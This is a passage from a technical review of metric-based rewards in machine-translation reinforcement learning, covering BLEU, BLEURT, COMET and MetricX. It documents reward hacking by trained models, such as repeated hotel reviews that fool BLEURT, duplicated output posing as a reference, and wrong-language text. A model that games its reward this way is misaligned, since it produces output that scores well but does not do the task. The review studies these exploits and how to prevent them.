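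The most direct recent test suggests that general sharpening is not the main effect, at least on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with GRPO. Sampling from a sharpened version of the original model brought no consistent gain. The researchers then generated text with the original model, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%. When the researchers kept the trained model's opening word but used the original model's first choice at the later positions, accuracy was only 14.7%. Reinforcement learning had changed few preferences, as Choshen and colleagues had also observed, but those changes accounted for most of the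 gain.

Mathematics scores can nevertheless rise even when the reward is meaningless. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

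Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that memorisation isn't the full explanation, because a strong Llama model also improved with random rewards. They tested whether the cause was clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. The Qwen model's entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy often improved in the unclipped runs, so peakiness doesn't explain these gains either. They propose that random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. This may explain why strong models are stable, but not why they improve, since the same calculation gives correct answers no advantage on average.

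Feng and colleagues' translation experiments make pure sharpening unlikely. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, they raised English–Chinese BLEU by 9 points with a BLEU reward and lowered it by 8 with a COMETKiwi reward. Training that ignored the reward could not have moved the score in opposite directions. In instruction following, too, Chang and colleagues' larger model gained about ten points from a BLEU reward and almost nothing from random rewards.

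### A control for BLEU as an auxiliary reward

BLEU's contribution is harder to identify when it is added to a learned reward. *TAT-R1* (2025) compared a COMET reward with COMET plus BLEU. Adding BLEU to the reward raised BLEU scores from 22.32 to 25.08 on Chinese–English and from 36.12 to 40.98 on English–Chinese, but lowered COMET scores, so the model did respond to BLEU. But if an added BLEU term improves human ratings, or prevents a decline, the references may not be the reason. Adding any unrelated number to the reward makes the advantages follow the learned score less closely, so the model exploits that score more slowly. This could be mistaken for a steadying effect of BLEU.

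One way to test whether the model learns from BLEU is to compute the real scores for each group and then shuffle them among the group's outputs. Three translations with BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30 might instead receive 0.30, 0.10 and 0.35. Shuffling keeps the size and spread of the added term but breaks its connection with the text. It is a better control than replacing BLEU with a constant, which would have no effect because GRPO would subtract it. The comparison needs three runs from the same starting model: the learned reward alone, the learned reward with shuffled BLEU, and the learned reward with real BLEU. The model learned something useful from the references if real BLEU leads to better human ratings than shuffled BLEU, but not if the two do equally well.

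That information could still be crude, such as a preference for the right language and length. A fourth run could test this by computing BLEU against the reference for a different source text of similar length. The researchers should also compare the finished models at matched entropy, as Yue and colleagues did, in case real BLEU merely sharpens the model more than shuffled BLEU does. They would need to repeat each run several times, because many of the reported gains from adding BLEU are only a point or two.

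## What happens to a metric when it is optimised

If training does optimise the reward, it will also exploit the reward's faults. Researchers usually measure a metric's agreement with human ratings on translations from ordinary systems, nearly all of which are attempts to translate the source. Training searches for whatever scores highest, which may be text that no ordinary system would write. So a metric that agrees better with human ratings is not necessarily harder to exploit. Li and colleagues' reward model, for example, was very accurate but still led to bad translations. Advocates of an auxiliary BLEU reward make the separate assumption that a word-level term protects a learned metric from exploitation.

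### The same translator trained on seven rewards

The most systematic test is *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues at Nanjing University and ByteDance. They first used next-word prediction to train small models to translate between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, in both directions. They then continued with minimum risk training, using 12 candidate translations per source sentence and one metric at a time as the reward.

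COMET, UniTE and BLEURT-20 were trained on human ratings. UniTE is built on the same language model as COMET, and BLEURT-20 is a later version of BLEURT that covers several languages. The other three metrics were BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore, which uses the probability that the text generator BART assigns to one text given another. UniTE was used both with and without the source text, which makes seven rewards.

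For each run, the researchers took the model at the point where its reward peaked and scored it on all the metrics. These are the changes from the starting model for English to German:

| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
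| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE, without source | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +3% |
| UniTE, with source | −39% | −15% | −2% | −4% |

A fall of more than 100% means the average score went from positive to negative, since BERTScore and COMET scores can be negative. With BLEURT as the reward, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero.

A metric's agreement with human judges would not have predicted these results. BLEURT and COMET both match human judges much better than BLEU does, but of the two, only BLEURT ruined the translation model when used as the reward. BERTScore, which is not trained on human ratings, did no damage.

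BLEURT failed as a reward in only some translation directions. BLEU also fell by 97% for English to Chinese and 51% for English to Finnish, but only by 1% to 7% for translation into English, where COMET scores rose. Shu and colleagues, who had trained only on translation into English, saw similarly mild effects. BLEURT peaked after 100 training steps for German to English, compared with 5,750 for English to German, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the metric when translating from German to English.

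In all six translation directions, training on COMET lowered BLEU, by 3% to 15%, and raised UniTE. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the translations stayed close in meaning to the references but used different words. That is plausible, although UniTE is weak evidence for it because it is so similar to COMET. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a fault that all the metrics share, and they had no human raters who might have noticed one.

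Training on BLEU hardly changed the model, which is the main reason BLEU looks safe in the table. From English into German and Chinese, the BLEU score never rose above its starting value, and in the other four directions it gained less than 1%. The researchers think there was little left to gain because they had already used BLEU to choose the starting models. They also drew the candidates by beam search, which tends to produce near-copies of one translation. This experiment therefore doesn't show that BLEU stays reliable under strong optimisation, and the unreadable summaries from training on ROUGE suggest that overlap metrics can fail too.

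### A hotel review for every sentence

The BLEURT-trained model produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The text praises a hotel's location and its largely obliging staff, repeats the praise in slightly different words, and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). A version that differs by one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two together made up more than a third of the output.

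BLEURT rates this hotel review highly whatever the reference, even though it is unrelated to the source. The review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) measured a lower average BLEURT score, 0.77, for ordinary translations by a capable translator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, over 14 language pairs.

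Yan and colleagues call such texts universal adversarial translations, and BARTScore has them too. The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore wrote "Mallorca!" over and over, and the two most frequent versions of this output appeared 141 and 137 times.

The proposed cause differs for each metric. For BLEURT, it is the translation model's training data. The German–English corpus contains many hotel reviews, which often say that the room was clean and comfortable. A model trained on it can easily produce a review instead of a translation, so one will sometimes appear among the candidates. If BLEURT overrates that review, minimum risk training makes it more probable, so it appears more often and is reinforced further.

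It is less clear why BLEURT overrates hotel reviews. Yan and colleagues point out that its training data came partly from translation corpora, and suggest that this led it to score similar text too highly. They did not test this by retraining BLEURT without the reviews. COMET was also trained on ratings of translations but did not make the same error, so the data is probably not the full explanation.

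The paper attributes BARTScore's weakness to its design. A metric based on the probability of a text favours texts that are easy to generate, such as a simple word repeated many times. When the reward was only the probability of the reference given the output, the translation model learned a different exploit, adding a certain suffix to a correct translation without lowering the score.

### Combining metrics as a repair

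Yan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the BLEURT collapse, both on English to German. One was to mix the BLEURT objective with ordinary next-word prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BLEURT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}}$$

The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. Stopping the pure BLEURT run before it collapsed gave larger gains on the three learned metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

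The other fix was to combine BLEURT with a second metric in the reward. Adding BERTScore kept the overlap scores nearly level and clearly raised the COMET and UniTE scores. Adding COMET raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5% and also preserved the scores on metrics that don't use human ratings. The gain in COMET was slightly larger than the gain from training on COMET alone.

The researchers checked that the hotel reviews were gone by computing the entropy of the output sentences, which is low when a few sentences recur often. It was 6.58 with BLEURT alone, about what 96 equally common sentences would give. With either combination, it was 11.55, the same as for the references. But any 3,003 different sentences would score 11.55, the base-2 logarithm of 3,003 and the highest possible value. The test therefore shows that the model stopped repeating itself but doesn't measure how well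 it translated.

These results support combining metrics, but they are not evidence about BLEU in particular, because neither combination that Yan and colleagues report included it. A word-level term was also unnecessary, since COMET, which scores the whole sentence, worked at least as well as BERTScore, which compares individual words.

Adding BLEU to the reward would probably have prevented this collapse too. The hotel reviews raised the average BLEURT score by roughly 0.1 but lowered BLEU from 0.28 to zero, so the sum of the two would have fallen. COMET penalised the reviews far more, falling by about 2, from near 0.5 to around −1.6. The BLEU penalty is also smallest on hard sentences, because genuine translation attempts that share few phrases with the reference already score near zero.

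Several recent systems combine an overlap metric with a learned one, the combination that Yan and colleagues left out. For example, the final reward in *Omnilingual MT* gives equal weight to chrF++ and MetricX. But combining rewards does not prevent every exploit. The reward in the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* also combines several scores, and the models still tended to repeat themselves late in training.

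### Checks that need no reference

A reward cannot be combined with BLEU when there are no references. Liu and colleagues faced this problem with WALAR, their method for training translation models for about 100 languages using only source texts. Their main reward was MetricX-24, whose scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

Training LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on this reward alone raised the share of its outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX-24 does not account for the language of the output, even when the output is a copy of the source. The model was exploiting this weakness, which Jinnai had also found.

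A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to exploit the input format of MetricX-24, which takes the source, the translation and an optional reference as a single string of text. The model wrote its translation twice, so the metric treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The model did this in every case, but none of the larger models did.

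WALAR adds a check that identifies each output's language and gives −25 if it is wrong, regardless of the output's other merits. Language identification alone often missed outputs that mix languages, so WALAR also uses another program to first remove any passages that are not in the main language.

The second check looks for additions and omissions by aligning words. A multilingual network turns each word of the source and the output into a vector, and two words count as aligned if each is a close enough match for the other. If $a$ pairs align, $m$ is the number of words in the source and $n$ the number in the output, the score is

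$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{a}{n}, \quad R = \frac{a}{m}$$

Added material lowers $P$ and omissions lower $R$. The full reward for an output in the right language is the MetricX-24 score plus $20\,r_{\text{align}}$.

Suppose a seven-word source means "the committee approved the budget on friday", and the output adds "after a long and heated debate". If the output's first seven words all align with the source, $P$ is 7/13, $R$ is 1 and the alignment score is 0.70. The penalty for the addition is then 6 points, a quarter of the MetricX-24 scale. BLEU would also penalise the addition, but it would penalise "the panel passed the budget" too, whereas word alignment should match "panel" with the source's word for "committee".

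The table shows how each check affected LLaMAX. The last two columns are averages for translation out of a set of representative languages. SpBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments. Outputs in the wrong language get the lowest possible XCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length (tokens) | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
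| MetricX-24, language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX-24, both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The reference translations averaged 62 tokens. With only the language check, the model wrote in the right language but added too much, and spBLEU fell below its starting level even though XCOMET rose by 5 points. Word alignment removed most of the excess length, but the version that added too much still scored slightly higher on XCOMET.

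Human annotators compared translations from the full WALAR method with the starting model's on two language pairs. They preferred WALAR's by 42% to 24% for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and by 51% to 10% for English to Kannada, and rated the rest equal. They did not judge the versions with fewer checks, so the evidence for each check comes from automatic scores.

A word-level term can protect a learned metric, and it doesn't have to be an overlap metric or use a reference. The checks do not change during training, and they target faults that Liu and colleagues had already seen. They can still be exploited. Word alignment gives high scores to words copied from the source, which led the model to mix languages until the researchers removed such passages before aligning. Raising the term's weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU on the development data from 12.9 to 19.7, but raising it to 25 lowered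 spBLEU to 16.7 and reduced both learned metrics.

The right checks also depend on the metric. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that CometKiwi-XL gave reference translations an average score of 0.55 and copies of the source 0.23. The more source text was mixed into a reference, the lower it scored. A language check would therefore matter less with this metric, at least against this exploit.

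### Why the reward cannot judge the result

Once a metric has been used as the reward, a high score on it no longer shows that a translation is good. The hotel reviews are an extreme case, but even a reliable metric will give inflated scores to outputs it helped select. Many papers still report scores on the metric they used as the reward. *MT3* (2025), on translating text in images, used the average of BLEU, chrF++ and METEOR as its reward and found that this average usually worked best when translations were scored with the same three metrics.

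The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one being optimised. Kovacs and colleagues tested this by optimising a metric without changing the model, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with ROUGE. They generated 128 translations of each source text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used a metric to select the best. When the metric needed a reference, they compared each translation with the others in the set, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

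The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs. MetricX here predicts errors, so lower is better.

| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no selection | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 18.5 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 27.1 |

Choosing by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL also improved scores on the other, so someone who optimised one and evaluated with the other would have seen a clear improvement. Choosing by BLEU changed almost nothing, as in the training experiments.

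Human raters marked errors in translations of 400 texts in each of six language pairs, and the translations chosen by a single learned metric were not generally better than the ordinary output. In four cases they were significantly worse, including those MetricX chose for Chinese to English. The chosen translations tended to be more fluent but less accurate. In one example, a seller says that an order has not gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both chose a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock.

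Kovacs and colleagues recommend selecting with many metrics. They ranked the 128 translations on each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The version that did best with human raters combined BLEU, chrF and other overlap metrics with learned ones, and it significantly beat the ordinary output. This is weak support for a BLEU term, because it is doubtful that the overlap metrics helped. The same set without them had the lower error score in five of the seven types of text in the English–German and Chinese–English results, although the differences were mostly small.

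Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for the problem of using the same or related metrics both to tune a system and to evaluate it. They compared translations from a 70-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model, neither tuned on a metric, and found that COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of the sentences. They then compared the smaller model's ordinary output with translations selected using COMET. For about a third of the sentences, the COMET score rose while the chrF score fell. Where the chrF score did not change, the COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. If two systems had not used the metric and differed by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

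Selection by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less, which is further evidence against evaluating with a metric closely related to the reward. Interference was milder when the researchers used a metric only to filter the training data. Each metric was still highest for a model trained on data filtered with that metric or a closely related one, but filtering improved scores on most metrics. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which, like filtering, affects the output through the model's parameters. The BLEURT collapse shows that the effects of reinforcement learning need not be mild.

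Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a method for correcting inflated COMET scores. It learns to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations by systems that did not optimise COMET. For a system that did optimise COMET, the predicted score replaces the real one. If COMET has risen but the other metrics have not, the predicted score stays low.

The test used a system from the 2024 WMT competition that had selected its translations with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked it first in every language pair, but human judges did not. The table shows how closely each metric's comparisons between this system and the others matched the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure also accounts for how certain each comparison is.

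| Metric | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction barely improved on the inflated COMET scores. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same data. Switching to XCOMET or MetricX was no better than keeping COMET. ChrF did much worse, although it is the least related to COMET, so an overlap metric's independence from the reward does not mean that it evaluates strong translations well.

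BLEU can still be a useful warning sign, because a collapse like the one with BLEURT shows up immediately as a BLEU score near zero. Smaller drops are harder to interpret. In Yan and colleagues' English–Chinese experiments, BLEU fell by 6% after training on COMET and by 97% after training on BLEURT. Feng and colleagues saw a 26% drop for the same language pair when they trained on COMETKiwi alone, but the two studies' models and training differ too much to tell from this comparison what caused it.

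The 2025 WMT competition showed that interference can distort a ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the entries for most languages by averaging the scores from MetricX-24, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two language-model judges. They warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for these metrics, and that averaging only partly corrects for this, because the learned metrics are closely correlated.

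Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent's Hunyuan family, came first in all but one language pair. For English to Egyptian Arabic, it scored 0.388 on XCOMET while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.267 and came eighth overall. GPT-4.1, one of the judges, scored Gemini higher, at 84.5 to 75.0. The exception was Bhojpuri, for which the organisers used only chrF++ because they did not trust the learned metrics for that language. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 there, though it may simply be bad at Bhojpuri.

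Human evaluation ranked the systems differently. Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT did considerably worse than the top systems, while Gemini beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller open models, so its training had not ruined it. But the reward in the Hunyuan report used a larger version of XCOMET and a language-model judge with prompts adapted from those the organisers used, so at least part of its lead in the automatic ranking probably came from interference. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward for the next version in which a language model scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit separately. This may be harder to exploit than a single overall score, but language-model judges also helped to produce the automatic ranking.

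## Whether the gains carry beyond the reference data

Training on BLEU requires references, which exist for only some languages and kinds of text, but the trained model may have to translate others. Li and colleagues gave a related reason for having RIVAL's reward model predict BLEU. They wrote that using BLEU directly as a reward "suffers from poor generalizability", and cited the paper that introduced BLEURT.

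That paper doesn't test the claim, because Sellam and colleagues compared how well metrics score finished texts and did not train a translator on any of them. They do say that BLEU and ROUGE "cannot appropriately reward semantic or syntactic variations of a given reference", but "reward" here only means giving a good score. Their concern about generalisation is that learned metrics can fail on text unlike the rated examples they were trained on. BLEU has no training data, and in their drift tests it sometimes beat a version of BLEURT that lacked the synthetic training stage.

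"BLEU generalises poorly as a reward" could mean at least four things:

- BLEU gives no credit to valid wordings that the reference doesn't use. This is what the BLEURT paper says, and it follows from the formula. Extra references reduce the problem.
- Nobody can compute BLEU for a source text that has no reference. This is also true of the formula, although researchers have found substitutes for the missing reference.
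- BLEU's agreement with people changes as the policy changes. The formula stays fixed, but the texts it scores do not. Sellam and colleagues found that every metric they tested agreed less with judges as translations improved, and Stiennon and colleagues saw ROUGE fall to chance on their best summariser. Learned metrics have this problem too.
- A model trained on BLEU may do worse on new domains or languages. This is a claim about the trained model, so testing metrics as judges can't settle it.

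Li and colleagues probably meant the lack of credit for other wordings, since they then complain that references contain errors and lack diversity. But their paper also reports how the trained models did on another language.

### German after training on Chinese and English

The RIVAL models in this test had trained only on translation between Chinese and English. These are their scores between English and German:

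| Training | BLEU, English to German | COMETKiwi | BLEU, German to English | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.23 | 71.53 | 36.85 | 74.18 |
| Supervised training | 22.16 | 67.88 | 34.69 | 71.19 |
| Ranking head only, round 1 | 25.15 | 71.48 | 35.17 | 73.69 |
| Ranking head only, round 3 | 23.96 | 69.81 | 34.82 | 72.76 |
| Both heads, round 1 | 26.44 | 71.50 | 35.35 | 73.49 |
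| Both heads, round 3 | 25.25 | 68.74 | 35.25 | 72.23 |

All the training made German translation worse, so the gains did not carry over. Supervised training lowered scores the most, by 5.1 BLEU points and 3.7 COMETKiwi points from English to German. Three rounds of RIVAL lowered them by 3.3 and 1.7 points with the ranking head alone, and by 2.0 and 2.8 points with the BLEU head added.

The BLEU head therefore preserved BLEU but lowered COMETKiwi. On the Chinese–English tests, the version with the BLEU head had ended well ahead on BLEU and slightly ahead on COMETKiwi. The reversal on COMETKiwi is small, about one point into German and half a point into English, but it doesn't support the idea that predicted BLEU helps a model keep its other languages.

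The German scores also fell from round to round, while most of the Chinese–English scores rose. With both heads, COMETKiwi for English to German was almost unchanged after one round but had dropped 2.8 points after three.

After three rounds, the version with both heads scored higher than supervised training on both metrics in both Chinese–English directions, and it still had better German. Reinforcement learning therefore does not seem to have done less damage merely because it taught the model less.

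Li and colleagues also tested their subtitle translators, which had no BLEU head, on translating medical text from Chinese to German. GPT-4o rated the starting model's translations 2.94 out of 4 on average, and the rating fell to 2.81 after supervised training. It was 2.96, 2.99 and 2.93 after the first, second and third rounds of RIVAL. The supervised model was as accurate as the starting model, but its translations were less complete and less coherent.

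None of these runs used the BLEU formula as the reward, so they do not show whether it generalises poorly.

### Three unseen translation directions

Feng and colleagues did use the formula. Their MT-R1-Zero models also trained only on translation between English and Chinese, with BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two as the reward. The table gives XCOMET scores for the larger models on three translation directions they had not trained on, with average BLEU in the last column. The supervised model trained on the same sentence pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the developer's assistant version of the model.

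| Training | English to Japanese | German to English | German to Chinese | Average | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU reward | 60.65 | 85.25 | 83.86 | 76.59 | 30.65 |
| COMETKiwi reward | 71.95 | 87.68 | 87.66 | 82.43 | 23.38 |
| Both rewards | 68.49 | 88.69 | 88.69 | 81.96 | 28.28 |
| Supervised training | 65.39 | 86.74 | 86.17 | 79.43 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.74 | 87.45 | 84.43 | 78.54 | 31.78 |

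Some of these figures are doubtful. The model trained on both rewards scores 88.69 on XCOMET and 68.74 on COMETKiwi in both German directions, although the test sets and target languages differ. At least one score in each pair is probably a copying error. All of this model's XCOMET and COMETKiwi scores also reappear in the paper's comparison with supervised training, in a row that is supposed to describe training on COMETKiwi alone. The single-reward rows do not have this problem. In English to Japanese, where no figure repeats across directions, the five models rank in the same order as they do on average.

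The model trained on BLEU comes last on XCOMET, but this is weak evidence of poor transfer. On the two directions it had trained on, it was already 6.6 XCOMET points behind the COMETKiwi model on average, and on the new directions it was 5.8 behind. Compared with supervised training, it was 3.4 points behind on the old directions and 2.8 on the new ones. By this metric the BLEU model was worse everywhere, and moving to new languages did not widen the gap. (XCOMET is also a close relative of COMETKiwi, which favours the model trained on COMETKiwi.)

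The comparison with the assistant version is also weak because Feng and colleagues started from a base model without instruction training and do not report its scores on these directions. We can't tell whether training on BLEU made the model worse at them or the assistant version was better prepared. The BLEU-trained model trailed the assistant version even on BLEU, mostly because of Japanese, where it scored 14.94 against 18.91. It scored higher from German to Chinese, 37.00 against 35.25, which suggests that some of what it had learned about writing Chinese carried over to a new source language.

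The researchers also tried literary translation, which changes the domain instead of the language. Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by 6.8 BLEU points and 3.4 XCOMET points, but the mislabelled row makes it unclear whether the reward included BLEU.

### Fewer hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020) had clearer success with BLEU in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. Using only medical text, they trained a German–English model and then continued with minimum risk training, with smoothed sentence-level BLEU and four candidates per sentence. They tested it on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. In a second experiment, they trained a model on legal text from German to Romansh, a small language of Switzerland, and tested it on blogs.

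| Test | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| German–English, medical (same domain) | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| German–English, four new domains | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| German–Romansh, law (same domain) | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| German–Romansh, blogs (new domain) | 18.0 | 18.7 |

Training on BLEU did not improve results on familiar text and improved them slightly on unfamiliar text. Two native German speakers also checked 500 translations per system for hallucinations, which are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up only 1% of translations of medical text. On the new domains they made up 33%, and minimum risk training cut this to 26%.

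One of the test sentences was "Wir haben ihn gefunden" (we found him). The original model translated it as "Do not pass it", and after minimum risk training the model translated it as "We have found it". Another sentence, from the Koran, was translated as a warning not to drive or use machines, presumably a phrase from the medicine leaflets in the training data.

Wang and Sennrich blame exposure bias. A model trained only to continue correct text can come to rely too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source. To test this, they measured the probability the model gave to each word of the reference and to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On new domains, the original model gave the reference a higher probability for only the first few words. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, so once the model had started on the wrong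 sentence, it would tend to continue it.

Minimum risk training raised the probabilities of later words in both sentences, but more in the reference. Small differences compound over a sentence. If each word of the right translation is 10% more probable than the corresponding word of a hallucination, the translation is 6.7 times as probable as the hallucination after 20 words.

The explanation also predicts that a wider search for the most probable translation will do harm, because it keeps more bad beginnings alive. When the search kept 50 candidates instead of 4, the original model's BLEU on new domains fell from 11.2 to 9.4, while the retrained model's fell from 12.0 to 10.9. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that models trained on BLEU lost less from a wide search. (Their large gains in a new domain are a different matter, since they computed the reward from references in that domain.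 That shows BLEU can adapt a model, but not that the gains carry over to text without references.)

BLEU itself probably contributes little to the gains. Wang and Sennrich tried no other metric, and their explanation depends on the model learning from its own outputs, which it would do with any sensible reward. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a way to expose a model to faulty beginnings without any reward, by replacing 10% of the words with random ones during ordinary training.

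### How a poor reward can train a model that transfers

Training with BLEU as the reward can improve a model's output on new text, even though BLEU can't detect paraphrases. The reward is needed only during training, when references are available, and it only has to rank a few outputs for the same source well enough to push the model in a useful direction. On new text, the result depends on what the model has learned to do and what it has forgotten.

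Reinforcement learning may make a model forget less because it barely changes the scores of unlikely words. Suppose the model gives a word the probability $P$. Supervised training on that word raises its score at a rate of $1-P$, whereas a policy gradient raises it at a rate of $P(r-\bar r)$, where $r$ is the word's reward and $\bar r$ the average. If $P$ is 0.001 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the supervised rate is 0.999 and the policy-gradient rate is less than 0.001. Choshen and colleagues saw such small policy-gradient updates as a weakness. But supervised training makes large changes wherever the reference differs from the model's own wording, even if only in style, and those changes can affect other languages that share the same parameters. This would explain why supervised training hurt RIVAL's German most, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

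Training can also reward a skill that is useful beyond the reference data. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* gives the best example. Its prompts include a dictionary and other aids, and its training data covered four varieties of Romansh and several unrelated small languages. One version of the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the references with supervised learning, and another was trained with GRPO using the overlap metric chrF as the reward. The table gives average chrF scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

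| Training | Romansh varieties in the training data | Two other Romansh varieties | Five unseen, unrelated languages | The same five, without the dictionary and other aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Supervised training | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| chrF reward | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Supervised training scored higher on Romansh than reinforcement learning with chrF as the reward, including on varieties absent from the training data. On unrelated languages, supervised training lowered the starting model's score, while training with chrF raised it by half. The pattern was the same for a smaller Llama model.

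The last column suggests why. The advantage of reinforcement learning disappears without the dictionary and other aids, so the model had learned to look things up but nothing about these languages. The supervised model had apparently stored more of the training languages in its parameters, since its Romansh score fell only from 0.60 to 0.46 without the aids, while the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 0.52 to 0.30.

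An example from Kalamang, a language of New Guinea, shows the difference. The reference translation is "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." In the supervised model's output, Rustam wants to wash his hands, while in the output of the model trained on chrF, he wants to wash and feels cold.

The study scored translations with chrF, the same metric it used as the reward, and had no human evaluation. Using the same metric for both can't fully explain the results, because the supervised model scored higher on it for Romansh. But the supervised model scored only 0.01 on Kachin, one of the five languages, which looks more like broken output than bad translation, so the comparison may exaggerate how much better training with chrF is in general.

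### Training without references

An overlap metric can still serve as a reward if another text replaces the reference. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had a model translate English sentences into another language and back. The reward was the overlap between the result and the original English. They trained models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters on six languages, including Wolof, Dyula and Central Aymara.

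The model does not seem to have exploited the reward by leaving the English untranslated, which would in principle make the return trip perfect. Measured against human references, the chrF++ scores of its translations from English rose for every language. Separate language models also rated the text as more natural in five of the six languages.

BLEU was the weakest reward in this setting. It raised chrF++ by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 2.47 for a chrF++ reward and 2.41 for the two combined. Part of the difference is due to scoring with chrF++, but Attia and Fikri point out that BLEU has few matches to count when the model is still bad at the language.

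Another substitute for references is the model's other outputs for the same prompt. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) scores each output by comparing it with these. The better version of its method reached an average COMET score of 0.748 on translation, compared with 0.638 for random rewards and 0.711 for generating 32 translations with the original model and choosing the one most like the rest. But comparing a model's outputs with each other can't reveal an error that they all share.

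Garcia-Estrada and colleagues dropped overlap altogether and trained on COMETKiwi combined with a measure of similarity in meaning. Their study shows most directly what doing without references costs, because they also gave the same models supervised training on human translations of the same 997 or so sentences. For the smaller model, the average gain over 13 languages was 1.1 chrF++ points after one pass of supervised training and 2.1 after three. Reinforcement learning, which also made three passes, gained 1.7. So it got about four fifths of the benefit without seeing a single translation. (The text and the table disagree on the gain for Traditional Chinese, at 3.94 and 5.07 points.)

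The results varied by language. On Basque, reinforcement learning did better than three passes of supervised training. On Arabic, it gained 0.1 points, while supervised training gained 1.3. On Yoruba, supervised training raised chrF++ but lowered the learned metric COMET-22, while reinforcement learning raised both.

The gains also carried over to other kinds of text. After training on 10,000 English news sentences, the larger model gained 4.9 points in Traditional Chinese, 3.0 in Swahili and 2.6 in Basque on a general test set. On a news test set, reinforcement learning beat three passes of supervised training in four languages and lost in five others, including Arabic and Polish. Both methods lowered the score in Belarusian.

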